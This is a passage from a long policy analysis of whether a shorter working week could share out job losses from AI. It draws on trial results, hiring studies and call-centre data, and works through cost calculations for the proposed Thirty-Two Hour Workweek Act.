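But few of these companies were likely to dismiss anyone. Several British managers joined because they were struggling to recruit and keep staff after the pandemic, and hoped that a four-day week would make them more attractive employers. These companies' willingness to share their productivity gains is weak evidence that a company with more staff than it needs would do the same.

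The trials suggest that a shorter week could help a company adopt AI by giving staff a reason to share time-saving ideas. People who expect such an idea to eliminate their job have good reason to keep it to themselves. The head of the British housing association said that the shared incentive of a day off led staff to discuss how to save time in ways they otherwise would not have. An employer who promised time off in return for using AI well might therefore find savings that a rival planning layoffs would miss, though nobody has tested this.

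### Linking a shorter week to AI

Warwick argues that AI could raise productivity enough for a four-day week, and cites an OECD finding that AI raised it by 5 to 25 percent in customer support, software development and consulting. Only a gain at the top of that range would be enough for a 32-hour week, but the estimates date from 2025 or earlier, and AI has improved a great deal since. Schor reports that several well-known figures, including Bill Gates and the banker Jamie Dimon, have said that AI will lead to a week of four days or less, though an employer who predicts a shorter week is not committed to offering one.

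Workers at Kickstarter, the fundraising website, won a four-day week in 2021, when management was supportive and employers were struggling to keep staff. By 2025 those conditions had reversed, and the workers went on strike for 42 days to keep the shorter week. Vishal Reddy, who runs the American campaign group WorkFour, cites the strike in Labor Notes' *Labor's Answer to A.I.?* as an example for other unions. He thinks they should demand a 32-hour week now, because workers will have less bargaining power once AI has displaced more of them.

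The strike supports Early and Gordon's view in *A 4-Day Work Week Sounds Great. How Do We Get One?* that voluntary schemes may not last without a law or a union contract. But the contract wording that Labor Notes quotes does not protect the number of jobs. It protects only the 32-hour week, on condition of "still achieving 100 percent productivity". If AI let half the staff do all the work, that clause would not stop the company from dismissing the other half and keeping the rest on four days.

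### A trial that would test job protection

To find out whether shorter hours prevent AI layoffs, researchers would need companies about to introduce AI that could take over much of their work. They would randomly assign half the companies to a shorter week and leave the others on their usual hours. Because both groups would be using AI, researchers could attribute a difference in employment to the shorter week.

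Suppose each group has 100 offices like the claims office, and AI removes a fifth of the work. After two years, offices on the usual week have an average of 84 people left, and those on the shorter week have 92. The shorter week has saved an average of eight jobs per office. If both groups are down to 84, the shorter week has saved no jobs, though it has given the remaining staff more free time.

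Payroll records would be a better source than managers' ratings. Researchers would have to count dismissals, new hires, contractors and posts that employers leave empty after a resignation, since a company can shrink without dismissing anyone. They would also need to follow people who leave, as the German studies of short-time work did, to see whether those people find other jobs. The pilots that OpenAI proposes would be much more useful if they included these measures as well as output and service quality.

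Such a trial would have to be large. If employment growth over two years typically varies by about 20 percentage points between similar companies, researchers would need roughly 100 companies in each group for an 80 percent chance of detecting an effect of eight points, and about 400 in each group for the same chance of detecting an effect of four. The British trial had 61 companies and no control group.

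Recruiting companies would be even harder, because those that expect to save money by dismissing people have little reason to volunteer for a trial that might stop them. A trial could start in industries where employers and unions already have an agreement for such cases. In the Saarland steel industry, a 2023 agreement lets companies where jobs are under pressure cut the week from 35 hours to 32 and pay workers for 33. Elsewhere, a government would probably have to pay companies to take part. It would have to pay the comparison group as well. Otherwise, as in France, the shorter week and the subsidy would arrive together, and their effects would be hard to separate.

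## Do AI job losses take a form that shorter hours can share out?

A shorter week works best when AI takes some work from everyone in a team, as it does in the claims office, because each person can then give up a few hours and nobody has to change jobs. The evidence up to late 2026 mostly points to losses that are hard to share out by cutting hours. Few companies have dismissed large numbers of people because of AI, but in some countries employers seem to be hiring fewer young people for jobs that AI can do, and call centres are shrinking.

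### Employment since ChatGPT

The most detailed evidence comes from *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), which uses monthly records from the American payroll company ADP. The sample covers 3.5 to 5 million full-time workers at companies that stayed in the data from January 2021 to June 2026. The paper sorts occupations into five groups by exposure to AI, which depends on how many of an occupation's tasks a language model could do or speed up.

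Between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11 percent in the two groups of jobs most exposed to AI and grew by about 10 percent in the other three. Young people's employment in the exposed jobs is 19 percent lower than if it had kept pace with the other three groups (0.89/1.10 = 0.81). A year earlier the shortfall was 15 percent. Experienced workers have no such gap. Total employment in the most exposed group rose by about 4 percent, compared with 6 percent for the whole sample.

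The gap between exposed jobs and other jobs opened because employers hired fewer young people into the exposed ones. Separations, which include both quitting and being let go, fell among young people in exposed jobs at least as much as in other jobs.

Brynjolfsson and his colleagues don't claim that AI caused the gap. Exposed occupations were already following a different trend before ChatGPT, especially during the pandemic, and they employ more graduates. Comparing occupations with similar shares of graduates cuts the gap between the most and least exposed groups from 18 percentage points to 9. Also allowing for interest rates and remote work leaves a gap of 8 points, an estimate too imprecise to distinguish from zero. Iscenko and Millet (2026) consider the AI explanation flawed. But the falls are concentrated in occupations where people mostly use AI to automate tasks, a pattern that a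 weak graduate job market wouldn't obviously produce. AI is probably part of the cause, but nobody can yet tell how large a part.

A French study also finds a fall in hiring. *Generative AI*, by Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues (Banque de France, October 2026), compares permanent contracts in occupations with different exposure to AI. Le Monde Informatique's *IA générative* reports that people aged 21 to 29 are getting about 75,000 fewer permanent jobs a year in the most exposed occupations.

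Statistics Canada economists, by contrast, saw no broad evidence in the agency's labour force surveys that AI had substantially reduced hiring or increased separations, according to CityNews' *Little evidence AI is to blame for decline in youth hiring* (2026). Youth hiring had fallen, but it fell more in jobs with little exposure to AI.

| Change since late 2022 | Jobs more exposed to AI | Jobs less exposed to AI |
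|---|---|---|
| United States: employment, ages 22–25 | −11% | +10% |
| France: permanent hires, ages 21–29 | −28% | −7.5% |
| Canada: hiring rate, ages 15–29 | −6% | −18% |

Differences in method probably explain only some of the conflict between these findings. The three studies measure different things and classify jobs differently. The ADP sample also overrepresents large companies and exposed occupations, and its gap is wider than the one in national surveys. In Canada, tariffs and large swings in immigration could hide a modest effect of AI, but the Canadian result is still not evidence of one.

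None of the three studies finds a wave of dismissals. In France, permanent contracts in the most exposed jobs also ended less often, with a drop of 23 percent among the same age group. Suppose 100 young people used to start in an occupation each year and 100 used to leave. If 72 now start and 77 leave, the occupation loses only five young workers a year, even though it hires 28 fewer. This may be why Bergeaud and his colleagues find no significant difference in total employment between companies that use AI heavily and others.

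Irwin and Brown (2026), in *1m+ missing jobs*, report a similar pattern across American white-collar work. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. Researchers at the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US estimate that white-collar employment is 1.5 million jobs below the pre-pandemic trend, and attribute the shortfall to people employers never hired. They caution that higher interest rates and over-hiring during the pandemic may explain part of it.

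Even if AI had caused the whole shortfall, offsetting it would take a much smaller cut in hours than campaigners propose. There are about 31.9 million white-collar jobs, and the trend implied 33.4 million. Spreading the current hours over 33.4 million jobs would shorten a 40-hour week to about 38.2 hours. A 32-hour week is a response to job losses that supporters expect but that have not happened yet.

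Genre and Parpais report that about 7,000 French companies surveyed in early 2026 expected AI to reduce employment moderately over the next three years. The companies did not expect to cut their prices much, so lower prices may do little to bring back demand for workers.

### Layoffs that companies blame on AI

Goldman Sachs counts 208,000 American layoffs that companies attributed to AI between May 2023 and October 2026, an average of about 5,000 a month. By comparison, US employers lay off or discharge roughly 1.7 million people in an ordinary month. Wilkins (2026) reports in *Employment Data Now Showing Signs of AI Taking Human Jobs* that only about 1,200 of the layoffs attributed to AI came in October 2026.

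The number of layoffs that companies attribute to AI is a poor measure of its effect on jobs. Companies with falling sales may prefer to tell investors that they are automating, which would inflate the count. The count also misses jobs that disappear when companies stop replacing people who leave. This undercount is probably the larger error, given the evidence on hiring.

Goldman also estimates that building data centres has raised construction employment by 319,000 (Lichtenberg 2026, *Goldman crunches the layoff math*). AI may therefore have created more jobs than companies say it has destroyed. But the construction jobs are little help to a graphic designer who has lost work and can't do electrical work.

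Larger losses may come later. Lichtenberg reports in *AI could displace one in 11 workers, Goldman says* (2026) that Goldman's Joseph Briggs thinks AI could displace one worker in 11, and finds that companies have usually waited for downturns to lay off workers because of automation. If every job lost a similar share of its work, a week of about 36 hours would share out a loss of that size.

The timing would be a problem for short-time work. In a recession, an employer could reduce staff hours because orders were down, while planning to do without some of those staff when orders recovered.

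### Call centres

Call centres are the clearest case of a whole occupation in decline. The workforce data company Revelio Labs reports in *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking* (October 2026) that worldwide headcount is 5.3 percent below its December 2023 peak. Headcount has fallen year on year for eight quarters in a row, most steeply in the latest. Before that, it had not fallen year on year in any quarter since 2009. The decline began in rich countries and coincided with the spread of AI chatbots.

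Other white-collar work in the same middle-income countries kept growing, so a general slowdown is unlikely to explain the losses, but the timing doesn't prove that chatbots caused them. In the United States, the losses again fall on the young. A policy brief from SIEPR, Stanford's economic policy institute, shows that employment of the youngest customer service staff fell while that of older staff held steady or grew.

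Cutting the week from 40 hours to just under 38 would be enough to share out a drop of 5.3 percent if the drop stopped there and every call centre had lost the same amount. Neither condition is likely to hold, because some centres will lose most of their calls while others lose few, and operators plan to go much further. The chief executive of one operator, TaskUs, expects AI agents to cut the cost of customer support by 25 to 50 percent.

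### A uniform cut in two occupations

Suppose a town has 100 call-centre agents and 100 nurses, all working 40 hours a week. AI takes over 30 percent of the agents' work and none of the nurses'. The government cuts everyone's week by 10 percent, to 36 hours. Assume the extra rest doesn't raise output per hour and both employers still have to get the same work done.

| | Call-centre agents | Nurses |
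|---|---|---|
| Hours of work needed each week | 2,800 | 4,000 |
| People needed on 40 hours | 70 | 100 |
| People needed on 36 hours | 78 | 111 |
| People available | 100 | 100 |
| Result on 36 hours | 22 out of work | 11 posts unfilled |

The shorter week saves eight agents' jobs but leaves 22 unemployed, and the hospital is 400 nursing hours short. The unemployed agents can't fill those hours without years of training. The hospital will have to pay overtime, close beds or recruit nurses from other hospitals, which now have the same shortage.

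A deeper cut, to a 28-hour week, would keep all 100 agents in work, but the hospital would need 143 nurses.

Adding up total hours hides the fact that people can't always do each other's work. The town needs 6,800 hours of work, and 200 people working 34 hours each would supply exactly that. Baker's and Tabarrok's calculations for the whole United States also treat hours as interchangeable.

In a November 2026 column for MustRead, *32 tunnin työviikko?*, the Finnish economist Roger Wessman argues that shorter hours do little to help people adjust because AI reduces the need for labour very unevenly across occupations. The French shift from lower-skilled staff to managers supports this objection. It is a little weaker for a small cut in hours in an economy where many people can change jobs, but it is the best objection to a uniform law.

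Supporters can answer that a 36-hour week would open up hours outside nursing too, in shops, hotels and offices where displaced agents could start at once. Revelio Labs finds that half of the call-centre workers who change jobs in middle-income countries already go into other customer service, sales or office work, usually for less pay. Only 10.8 percent reach better-paid jobs in areas such as technical support or software. So a shorter week could create some vacancies that displaced agents can fill, but many would be in jobs that AI may affect next.

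Experienced workers may find the move hardest. Lichtenberg reports in *Goldman says AI layoffs are starting to leave a 'long-lasting' scar* (2026) that workers aged 35 and over suffer most when they lose a job to AI, and that finding another takes about five weeks longer.

### Setting the cut by company or industry

A better answer to Wessman is that a cut in hours doesn't have to be the same for every employer. In the town, the call centre could go down to 28 hours a week while the hospital stayed on 40. All 100 agents would keep their jobs and the hospital would lose no nursing hours. Volkswagen made this kind of agreement in 1993, and the German metal industry let individual companies do the same.

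This removes the shortage of nurses but concentrates the cost in the sector that has lost work. If weekly pay falls in proportion to hours, agents lose 30 percent of their wages. If weekly pay stays the same, an hour of an agent's time costs 43 percent more (40/28 = 1.43), and the call centre has to compete with rivals that dismissed their surplus staff, some of them abroad. The economist Emma Harrington told Fortune (2026) that AI makes it easier to trade labour between countries because language is less of a barrier.

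The agreement would also need frequent revision. If AI went on to take half of the original work, saving every job would require a 20-hour week. Italy's experience with short-time work suggests that at some point it is kinder to help agents leave while they can still find other work.

Unions and employers also have to negotiate these agreements. In Germany, unions and employers' associations bargain for whole industries, but in the United States only about 6 percent of private-sector workers belong to a union. Many call-centre agents work for banks, insurers and hospitals, so an agreement for the call-centre industry would not cover them. The Thirty-Two Hour Workweek Act sets one threshold for every industry it covers, so Wessman's objection applies to it in full.

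### When employers stop hiring beginners

A fall in hiring is harder to share out than a round of layoffs. Suppose 20 of the claims office's 100 people leave each year and the manager usually replaces them with beginners. This year AI starts doing a fifth of the work, so the manager hires nobody. The office ends the year with 80 people working 40 hours a week and has dismissed no one.

A promise of no dismissals, like the one at Volkswagen, would have changed nothing. Short-time work wouldn't have helped either, because none of the staff has lost any hours. To share the loss, the remaining 80 would have to go down to 32 hours and the manager would have to hire 20 beginners. At full weekly pay, those beginners would add $24,000 a week to the wage bill, and training them would cost $400,000. The existing staff might campaign for the free time, but the people who would get the jobs don't work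 there and have no say.

It is also doubtful that beginners could do the work. If AI handles the simple claims, the hours that experienced assessors give up would have been spent on difficult ones. Brynjolfsson and his colleagues suggest that AI replaces knowledge from textbooks and written procedures, and makes knowledge gained through practice more valuable. A shorter week would then increase demand for experienced assessors, who already have jobs.

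Still, that demand could eventually help beginners. If experienced assessors worked fewer hours, the office would run short of them sooner and have more reason to train new ones. But a subsidy for hiring beginners would encourage this training more directly.

### Where the time saved by AI goes

Much of the case for a shorter week rests on the idea that AI saves time that employers could give back to their staff. So far, hardly any of the time saved has become time off.

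Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard, in *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), surveyed 25,000 Danish workers in 11 occupations exposed to AI in 2023 and 2024 and linked their answers to official records. People who used chatbots saved about 3 percent of their working time, or a little over an hour a week. More than 80 percent of those who saved time spent it on other work, while fewer than 10 percent took more breaks or leisure. Chatbots had no measurable effect on pay or recorded hours, and the estimates ruled out a change of more than about 1 percent. AI has improved a great deal since then, so the savings are probably larger today, but the survey is still good evidence of how workers use the time they save.

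American data suggest that AI may even lengthen the working day. In *AI and the Extended Workday* (2025), Wei Jiang and three co-authors used diaries from 2004 to 2023 in which people recorded how they spent a day. Greater exposure to AI was associated with longer working hours and less leisure, especially where employers could monitor staff closely and workers had little bargaining power. The diaries can't fully separate the effects of AI from those of other changes in the same jobs, such as the growth of remote work.

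Aruna Ranganathan and Xingqi Maggie Ye observed this in an eight-month study of an American technology company with about 200 employees (*AI Doesn't Reduce Work—It Intensifies It*, 2026). Staff worked faster, took on tasks that colleagues used to do, and let work spread into breaks and evenings, often without being asked. One company is a narrow basis for conclusions about other workplaces, but the study helps explain why the diaries might show longer days.

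Wilkins reports a more dramatic figure from the workplace analytics company ActivTrak, which found that people who use AI in their jobs work 90 minutes a day longer than people who don't. That would be an extra day's work each week, which is too much to attribute to AI. People with heavy workloads probably have more reason to use it.

The Danish and American studies differ on whether hours have stayed the same or risen, but none shows that they have fallen. Schawbel (2026), in *AI will not give you Fridays off*, expects this to continue. He has studied the four-day week for seven years and thinks it benefits companies and staff, but he argues that under American capitalism efficiency gains go into producing more. In his 2018 survey, 45 percent of workers thought they could finish their work in five hours a day without interruptions, yet many were working more than 40 hours a week.

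Incentives are the main reason that time saved with AI doesn't automatically become time off. A salaried worker who finishes early is still paid for the rest of the day, so the employer can ask for more work at no extra cost. An hourly worker who goes home early loses pay. Both may prefer to hide the time they save to avoid being given more work. The savings also come in scattered minutes, and an hour spread over a week can't become a day off unless the whole team reorganises its schedule. Turning the saved time into shorter hours therefore requires a law, a union contract or a company policy such as the ones in the four-day-week trials.

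Such a rule might help beginners more than it first appears to. If AI saves each of the claims office's 100 people 3 percent of their time, the office gains 120 hours a week. When three people leave, their colleagues can use those hours to cover the work, so the manager doesn't need to replace them. Nobody loses a job, but the office hires three fewer beginners. If the staff had taken the 120 hours as time off, the office would still have had three vacancies to fill. This is probably the strongest argument for shorter hours that fits the evidence on hiring, though it again depends on beginners being able to do the work.

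### Salaried staff outside the law

In the United States, a lower overtime threshold would not cover many of the people whose jobs are most exposed to AI, because they are salaried and exempt from overtime rules. An employer can ask an exempt programmer to work 45 hours a week for the same salary, whether the threshold is 40 hours or 32.

Four large exposed occupations give a rough idea of the overlap. Most of the roughly 2.7 million customer service representatives and 1.5 million bookkeeping clerks in the United States qualify for overtime, while most of the roughly 1.7 million software developers and 1.4 million accountants and auditors don't. On these figures, the Act would cover a little under 60 percent of the people in the four occupations. The share for all exposed jobs could be quite different.

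Leaving out the other 40 percent or so would weaken the policy where young people seem to have fared worst. A software company could keep its experienced developers on long hours, give them better AI tools and continue to hire few beginners, and the Act would not raise its costs. The Act would also make exempt staff cheaper relative to everyone else. A bank whose call-centre agents moved to 32 hours might give some of their work to salaried supervisors, whose extra hours cost it nothing. The duties test limits this, since a supervisor who mostly answers calls should lose the exemption, but an employer may not apply the test correctly unless somebody complains.

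Congress could extend overtime to more salaried staff by raising the salary below which everyone qualifies, currently $684 a week. But this would give employers a new reason to avoid hiring beginners. Suppose the new floor is $1,200. A junior analyst on $1,000 a week would gain the right to overtime after 32 hours, while a senior analyst on $2,000 would remain exempt. If both kept working 40 hours, the junior's week would cost between $1,100 and $1,375, depending on how the courts read the Act's pay clause, and the senior's would still cost $2,000. Extending overtime to salaried staff by occupation, whatever their pay, would avoid this problem, but Congress would have to rewrite exemptions that date back to 1938.

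## Who would pay, and would dearer labour speed up automation?

Cutting the working week from 40 hours to 32 on the same weekly pay makes an hour of work 25 percent more expensive. If output per hour rises by less than that, somebody has to cover the difference. Workers can help cover it by going without raises, employers by accepting lower profits, customers by paying higher prices, and taxpayers by subsidising employers. In France, workers went without raises for a while and taxpayers covered much of the rest.

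### How a four-year phase-in changes the burden

The Thirty-Two Hour Workweek Act allows about four years to reach 32 hours, and output per hour would grow during that time. The table's figures are based on the assumptions that weekly pay and other costs per worker rise at the rate of inflation and that the shorter week itself does not affect output per hour.

| Productivity growth per year | Total gain after four years | Rise in labour cost per unit of output | Years until the gain reaches 25% |
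|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 8.2% | 15.5% | 11.3 |
| 3% | 12.6% | 11.1% | 7.5 |
| 4% | 17.0% | 6.9% | 5.7 |
| 5% | 21.6% | 2.8% | 4.6 |

To break even after four years, productivity would have to grow by 5.7 percent a year.

Workers pay in every row by giving up the raises that higher productivity would normally have brought. If pay had kept up with 2 percent annual growth, someone on $1,000 a week would be earning $1,082 after four years, so they give up $82 a week for the free time. In the claims office, the labour cost of each claim rises from $30 to $34.64. At 5 percent growth, the worker gives up $216 a week and the cost of each claim rises only to $30.85. Fast growth makes the reform easier for employers mainly because workers have larger raises to give up.

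Inflation can shift much of the cost of shorter hours to workers without a cut in nominal pay. A ban on reducing weekly pay, like the one in the Act, does not stop rising prices from eroding it. If prices rise by 3 percent a year and the employer freezes pay for four years, workers lose 11 percent of their purchasing power, and few would call that full pay. If productivity also grows by 2 percent a year, the employer's labour cost per unit of output rises by less than 3 percent after inflation over the four years.

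### Profits, prices and subsidies

Employers as a group have more room to pay than they used to. Labour's share of American business output fell to 53.0 percent in the third quarter of 2026, the lowest since records began in 1947, according to Times of Oman's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026). If the 15.5 percent rise in the table's first row applied to all workers and employers absorbed all of it, labour's share would rise to about 61 percent, and the share left for owners, lenders and new equipment would fall from 47 percent to 39.

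Some companies could afford that, but a restaurant that spends a third of its revenue on staff and keeps 5 percent as profit would lose all its profit and have to raise prices or close. If every employer passed on the full cost, prices would be about 8 percent higher than otherwise, and workers would pay part of it as customers.

A subsidy would spare both workers and employers. To keep the claims office's labour cost at $30 a claim after four years of 2 percent productivity growth, the government would have to pay the office $161 a week for each worker. That is about $8,400 a year, or $84 billion a year for ten million workers. The subsidy could shrink as productivity grew, but it would take another seven years to reach zero, and only if workers still got no raises above inflation.

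American employers have an extra reason to resist hiring because they pay for health insurance by the person, not by the hour. Schor says this works like a tax on employment in *Americans Are Overworked. Could AI Change That?*, an extract from her book published by Behavioral Scientist. The economist Michael Meeropol (2026) suggests that a national health plan could change the calculation dramatically. If insurance makes up $120 of the claims office's $200 in other costs and the government takes it over, an hour of work on the 32-hour week costs $33.75, which is 12.5 percent above the old level instead of 25 percent. Taxpayers would pay for the insurance, but it would also cover people who lose their jobs.

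### Would AI's gains cover the cost?

The economy is still near the top of the table, though supporters expect AI to push it towards the bottom. American output per hour rose by 2.1 percent in the year to the third quarter of 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*. It has grown by 2.2 percent a year since late 2019, up from 1.5 percent between 2007 and 2019. If workers had taken all of the latest year's gain as free time, a 40-hour week would have become about 50 minutes shorter, whereas the Act would shorten the week by two hours each year.

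Workers did not get all of the gain in pay either. Hourly pay rose only 1.0 percent after inflation over the same year, Times of Oman reports. Part of the gap comes from statisticians using different price indexes for pay and output, but the gap still supports the complaint that employers are keeping much of the gain.

Supporters quote Schor's estimate that 35 million American workers, or 28 percent of the workforce, could move to a 32-hour week within a decade. Sataua attributes the estimate to Schor's 2026 analysis for the Political Economy Research Institute at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, but Garcia, Kikuchi and Stronge (2023) published the same numbers for the think tank Autonomy in November 2023, with 2033 as the deadline, and Schor's book credits Autonomy. The identical figures suggest that the 2026 analysis repeats the earlier estimate, in which case three years of the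 decade have already passed.

Hurst (2023), in *Millions could be working a four-day week by 2033 thanks to AI*, explains the method behind the British edition of the report, which the American edition presumably shares. Autonomy combined a Goldman Sachs estimate that AI would raise productivity by 1.5 percent a year with American government data on the tasks in each occupation. Over ten years, that growth compounds to 16 percent, enough to shorten a 40-hour week to about 34.5 hours. Some workers reach 32 hours because AI can help with more of their tasks than average.

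The estimate also assumes that workers take all of AI's contribution as time off rather than pay. Garcia and colleagues treat a 10 percent productivity gain as enough for 10 percent fewer hours, but it is enough for only 9.1 percent fewer. They also say that 128 million workers, or 71 percent of the labour market, could cut their hours by at least a tenth. That implies a workforce of 180 million, while the figure of 35 million, or 28 percent, implies one of 125 million.

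Autonomy did not present the estimate as a forecast. Computer Weekly's *AI productivity gains could result in four-day weeks for millions* quotes the think tank as calling it "an opportunity and not a destiny" that depends on wages, government policy and union strength.

This result depends on the assumed gain of 1.5 percent a year. Penn Wharton Budget Model's *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth* projects that AI will add a total of 1.5 percent by 2035, enough to shorten the working week by about 35 minutes. That estimate dates from 2025 and looks low given how much AI has improved since. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), a study from the AI company Anthropic, sets out three possible paths to 2030. In the most modest, AI adds less than half a percentage point to economic growth, which would still leave productivity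 growth below 3 percent. Baker, who favours shorter hours, thinks the more careful studies point at most to a repeat of the 1990s technology boom.

### Some companies gain much more than others

The average matters less to an employer than what AI does in its own business. *Goldman finds ‘no meaningful relationship between AI and productivity’* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that Goldman Sachs found no meaningful link across the economy, but a productivity gain of about 30 percent in two particular uses. That is more than a 32-hour week needs, but a worker who spends only half their time on such tasks becomes 13 percent more productive overall, which is not enough.

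Adoption is uneven too. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* finds that 18 percent of firms were using AI in at least one part of their business around the end of 2025. Among very large firms in information, professional services and finance, the share was 50 to 60 percent.

Suppose a uniform law cut the working week from 40 to 32 hours without reducing weekly pay. A software company whose hourly productivity had risen 30 percent would still see its labour costs per unit of output fall by 4 percent, while a restaurant whose productivity had risen 2 percent would see them rise by more than 22 percent. Higher average productivity across the country would not help the restaurant pay its wages unless the government taxed the software company and subsidised the restaurant.

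Executives report small productivity gains from AI so far. Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues surveyed 734 US financial executives around the end of 2025 for *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce* (2026). They reported that AI had raised revenue per employee by about 0.6 percent that year, and expected a further 1.6 percent at small companies and 2.4 percent at large ones in 2026. NBER's *Global Evidence on Business Use of AI* (2026) reports that 89 percent of nearly 6,000 executives surveyed in four countries had seen no effect on productivity over the previous three years. The American executives in that survey expected a productivity gain of 2.3 percent over the next three. Both surveys predate the AI models of 2026, so the gains may already be larger.

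Baslandze and colleagues find that companies make most of these gains by improving their products and reaching more customers, not by doing the old work in less time. If the claims office uses AI to win better-paid contracts, it earns more per employee, but its assessors still need 40 hours to get through their claims. To shorten their week, the office would have to hire more people. It could afford to do so, and this would create jobs.

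Supporters can also count the gains from reorganising work. In an interview with the software company SAP, Schor puts the rise in productivity in the four-day-week trials at about 13 percent. Adding growth of 2 percent a year for four years brings the total to 22 percent, so labour costs per unit of output would rise by only about 2 percent. This is the most favourable calculation for the Act, but it assumes that hospitals and restaurants can find as much wasted time as the companies that volunteered for the trials. It also means that employers would need almost no new staff to make up for the shorter hours.

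### Dearer hours make AI a better buy

The reform could defeat its own purpose, because a 25 percent rise in the cost of an hour makes more software worth buying.

How much dearer labour speeds up automation depends on how fast AI gets cheaper. Suppose an employer automates a task as soon as AI can do it for less than a person costs. Dearer labour then brings the switch forward by about four months if the price of AI for that task halves every year, and by about two years if it falls by 10 percent a year. Where the price halves every year, people would soon have lost the task anyway. The lasting damage is to tasks for which the price of AI settles between the old cost of labour and the new one, because people would otherwise have kept them.

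The employment formula given earlier can include a fall in demand that has already happened. If AI has reduced the labour employers want by 10 percent at the old cost, a pay-preserving cut in hours changes employment as follows:

new employment / old employment = 0.9 × (*h* × *e*)^(η − 1)

As before, *h* is the new week as a share of the old one, *e* is the effect of shorter hours on output per hour, and η is the elasticity of labour demand. A worker's effective hours, *h* × *e*, are what they produce in a week compared with before. Employment returns to its old level when the right-hand side equals one. With η at 0.5, that requires effective hours of 0.9² = 0.81, a fall of 19 percent.

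| Elasticity (η) | Fall in effective hours that restores employment | Length of the week if *e* = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 36 hours |
| 0.25 | 13% | 34.8 hours |
| 0.5 | 19% | 32.4 hours |
| 0.75 | 34% | 26.2 hours |
| 1 or more | No cut restores it | None |

If the elasticity of labour demand is 0.5, a 32-hour week would offset a 10 percent loss of jobs almost exactly. If it is one, the shorter week would restore none of those jobs. If it is two, as the Portuguese results imply, the loss would grow to 28 percent.

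Cheap AI may raise the elasticity. Suppose AI could do 360 of the claims office's remaining 3,600 weekly hours for the equivalent of $35 an hour. The manager leaves those hours to people while labour costs $30 an hour, but gives them all to AI once labour costs $37.50. This 10 percent cut in labour after a 25 percent rise in its cost adds about 0.4 to the elasticity. The rise would not have affected those hours if AI cost $60 an hour, because people would still be cheaper, or if it cost $20, because AI would already be doing the work. Employment is therefore most sensitive to the cost of labour while AI and people cost about the same. It could become less sensitive later, once people do only what AI can't.

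### Evidence from minimum wages and ageing

Nobody has measured whether a shorter week speeds up the adoption of AI, but there is evidence on minimum wages, which also make labour dearer. In *People versus machines*, Lordan and Neumark (2018) studied workers in the United States with no more than a high-school education from 1980 to 2015. They counted a job as automatable if it consisted largely of routine tasks. A 10 percent rise in the minimum wage reduced the share of these workers in automatable jobs by about 1 percent, and by 1.8 percent in manufacturing. Workers in automatable jobs also became more likely to end up out of work, especially the oldest and youngest.

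These effects are modest. At the same rate, a 25 percent rise would lower the automatable share of low-skilled jobs from 30 percent to just over 29. But Lordan and Neumark found no further effect in later years, which suggests that employers adjust quickly, so a four-year phase-in might not delay automation much. The Manhattan Institute, a conservative think tank, points to some evidence in Lordan and Neumark's work that the effects have grown as machines have become cheaper. A minimum wage also raises the cost of employing only the lowest-paid workers, while the Act would raise the cost of employing bookkeepers and customer service staff, whose work AI can do more easily than a cleaner's.

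Ageing tests the same idea more slowly, because labour becomes dearer as a country has fewer young and middle-aged people for factory work. Acemoglu and Restrepo (2021), in *Demographics and Automation*, found that ageing explains about 35 percent of the difference between countries in the adoption of industrial robots. In 2014, Germany had 17.1 robots per thousand industrial workers and South Korea had 19.7, compared with 8.4 in the younger United States. The result holds when they predict ageing from past birth rates, so it isn't just that countries with many robots attract fewer young immigrants. Ageing countries also developed and exported more automation technology. A shorter week in a large economy could likewise encourage companies to invent labour-saving AI that employers elsewhere would then use.

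They found no such effect on computers, which mostly help people work instead of replacing them. Companies are buying both AI tools and AI agents. Dearer labour may do little to spread the tools if they resemble computers, but it may do a lot to spread the agents if they resemble robots.

Automation can increase without reducing the number of jobs. MIT News reports that robots in Germany have mostly made up for missing workers, while those in America have more often displaced people. A hospital on a shorter week would be short of nurses, like the German factories short of workers, and might use AI to save the time nurses spend on paperwork. AI would be more likely to displace workers at a call centre that already has more agents than it needs, as robots have in America.

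### Why not subsidise jobs and leave hours alone?

Subsidies can prevent a shorter week from destroying jobs, but the French research implies that the same money would have raised employment without a cut in hours. The hardest question for supporters is therefore what the shorter week adds to the subsidies.

Suppose AI has lowered the claims office's demand for labour by 10 percent. If the elasticity is two, no cut in hours at the same weekly pay helps, but a subsidy of 5 percent of labour costs saves all ten jobs at about $620 a week each, around half of what each person costs to employ. If the elasticity is 0.5, the subsidy has to be 19 percent. Because the office collects it for all 100 people, each job saved costs the public $2,280 a week, almost twice what the person costs to employ. A shorter week is most useful in this second case. Supporters therefore have a reasonable economic case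 only for employers who would keep most of their staff even if labour became dearer. Even that case is weaker if the subsidy can be limited to new hires, which would cost less.

They more often reply that free time is worth having for its own sake. Paul Romer, an economist at Boston College, argues there that society should pursue quality of life and that people with shorter hours are more satisfied. That is a good reason for a shorter week, but it means voters would be paying for free time rather than for a response to job loss. At 2 percent productivity growth, the subsidy of $161 a week pays for eight free hours, or about $20 an hour, and some workers would rather have the money.

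Schor replies, in the Behavioral Scientist extract, with an argument about bargaining power. She argues that employers like long hours because someone with one 40-hour job has twice as much to lose by challenging the boss as someone with two 20-hour jobs. Taken literally, this doesn't support a cut at full pay, since a worker who earns $1,000 for 32 hours loses just as much if fired as one who earns it for 40, and would find the job harder to replace. Her argument works better if shorter hours make labour scarce, because workers can then find another job easily. But shorter hours have not yet been shown to make labour scarce when AI is reducing demand for it.

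People may accept AI more readily if it gives them Fridays off than if the government pays their employer to keep them on. Supporters quoted in Axios' *The four-day workweek gets a new booster* (2025) expect staff who get time back to find creative ways to use AI, a possibility that the four-day-week trials also raised. If they are right, a shorter week would help produce the gains that pay for it, which a wage subsidy would not. A shorter week might also last longer than a subsidy, since a government can drop a subsidy in one budget, while taking away a free day would anger millions of people. France's 35-hour standard survived the right's return to power.

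### Taxing automated labour

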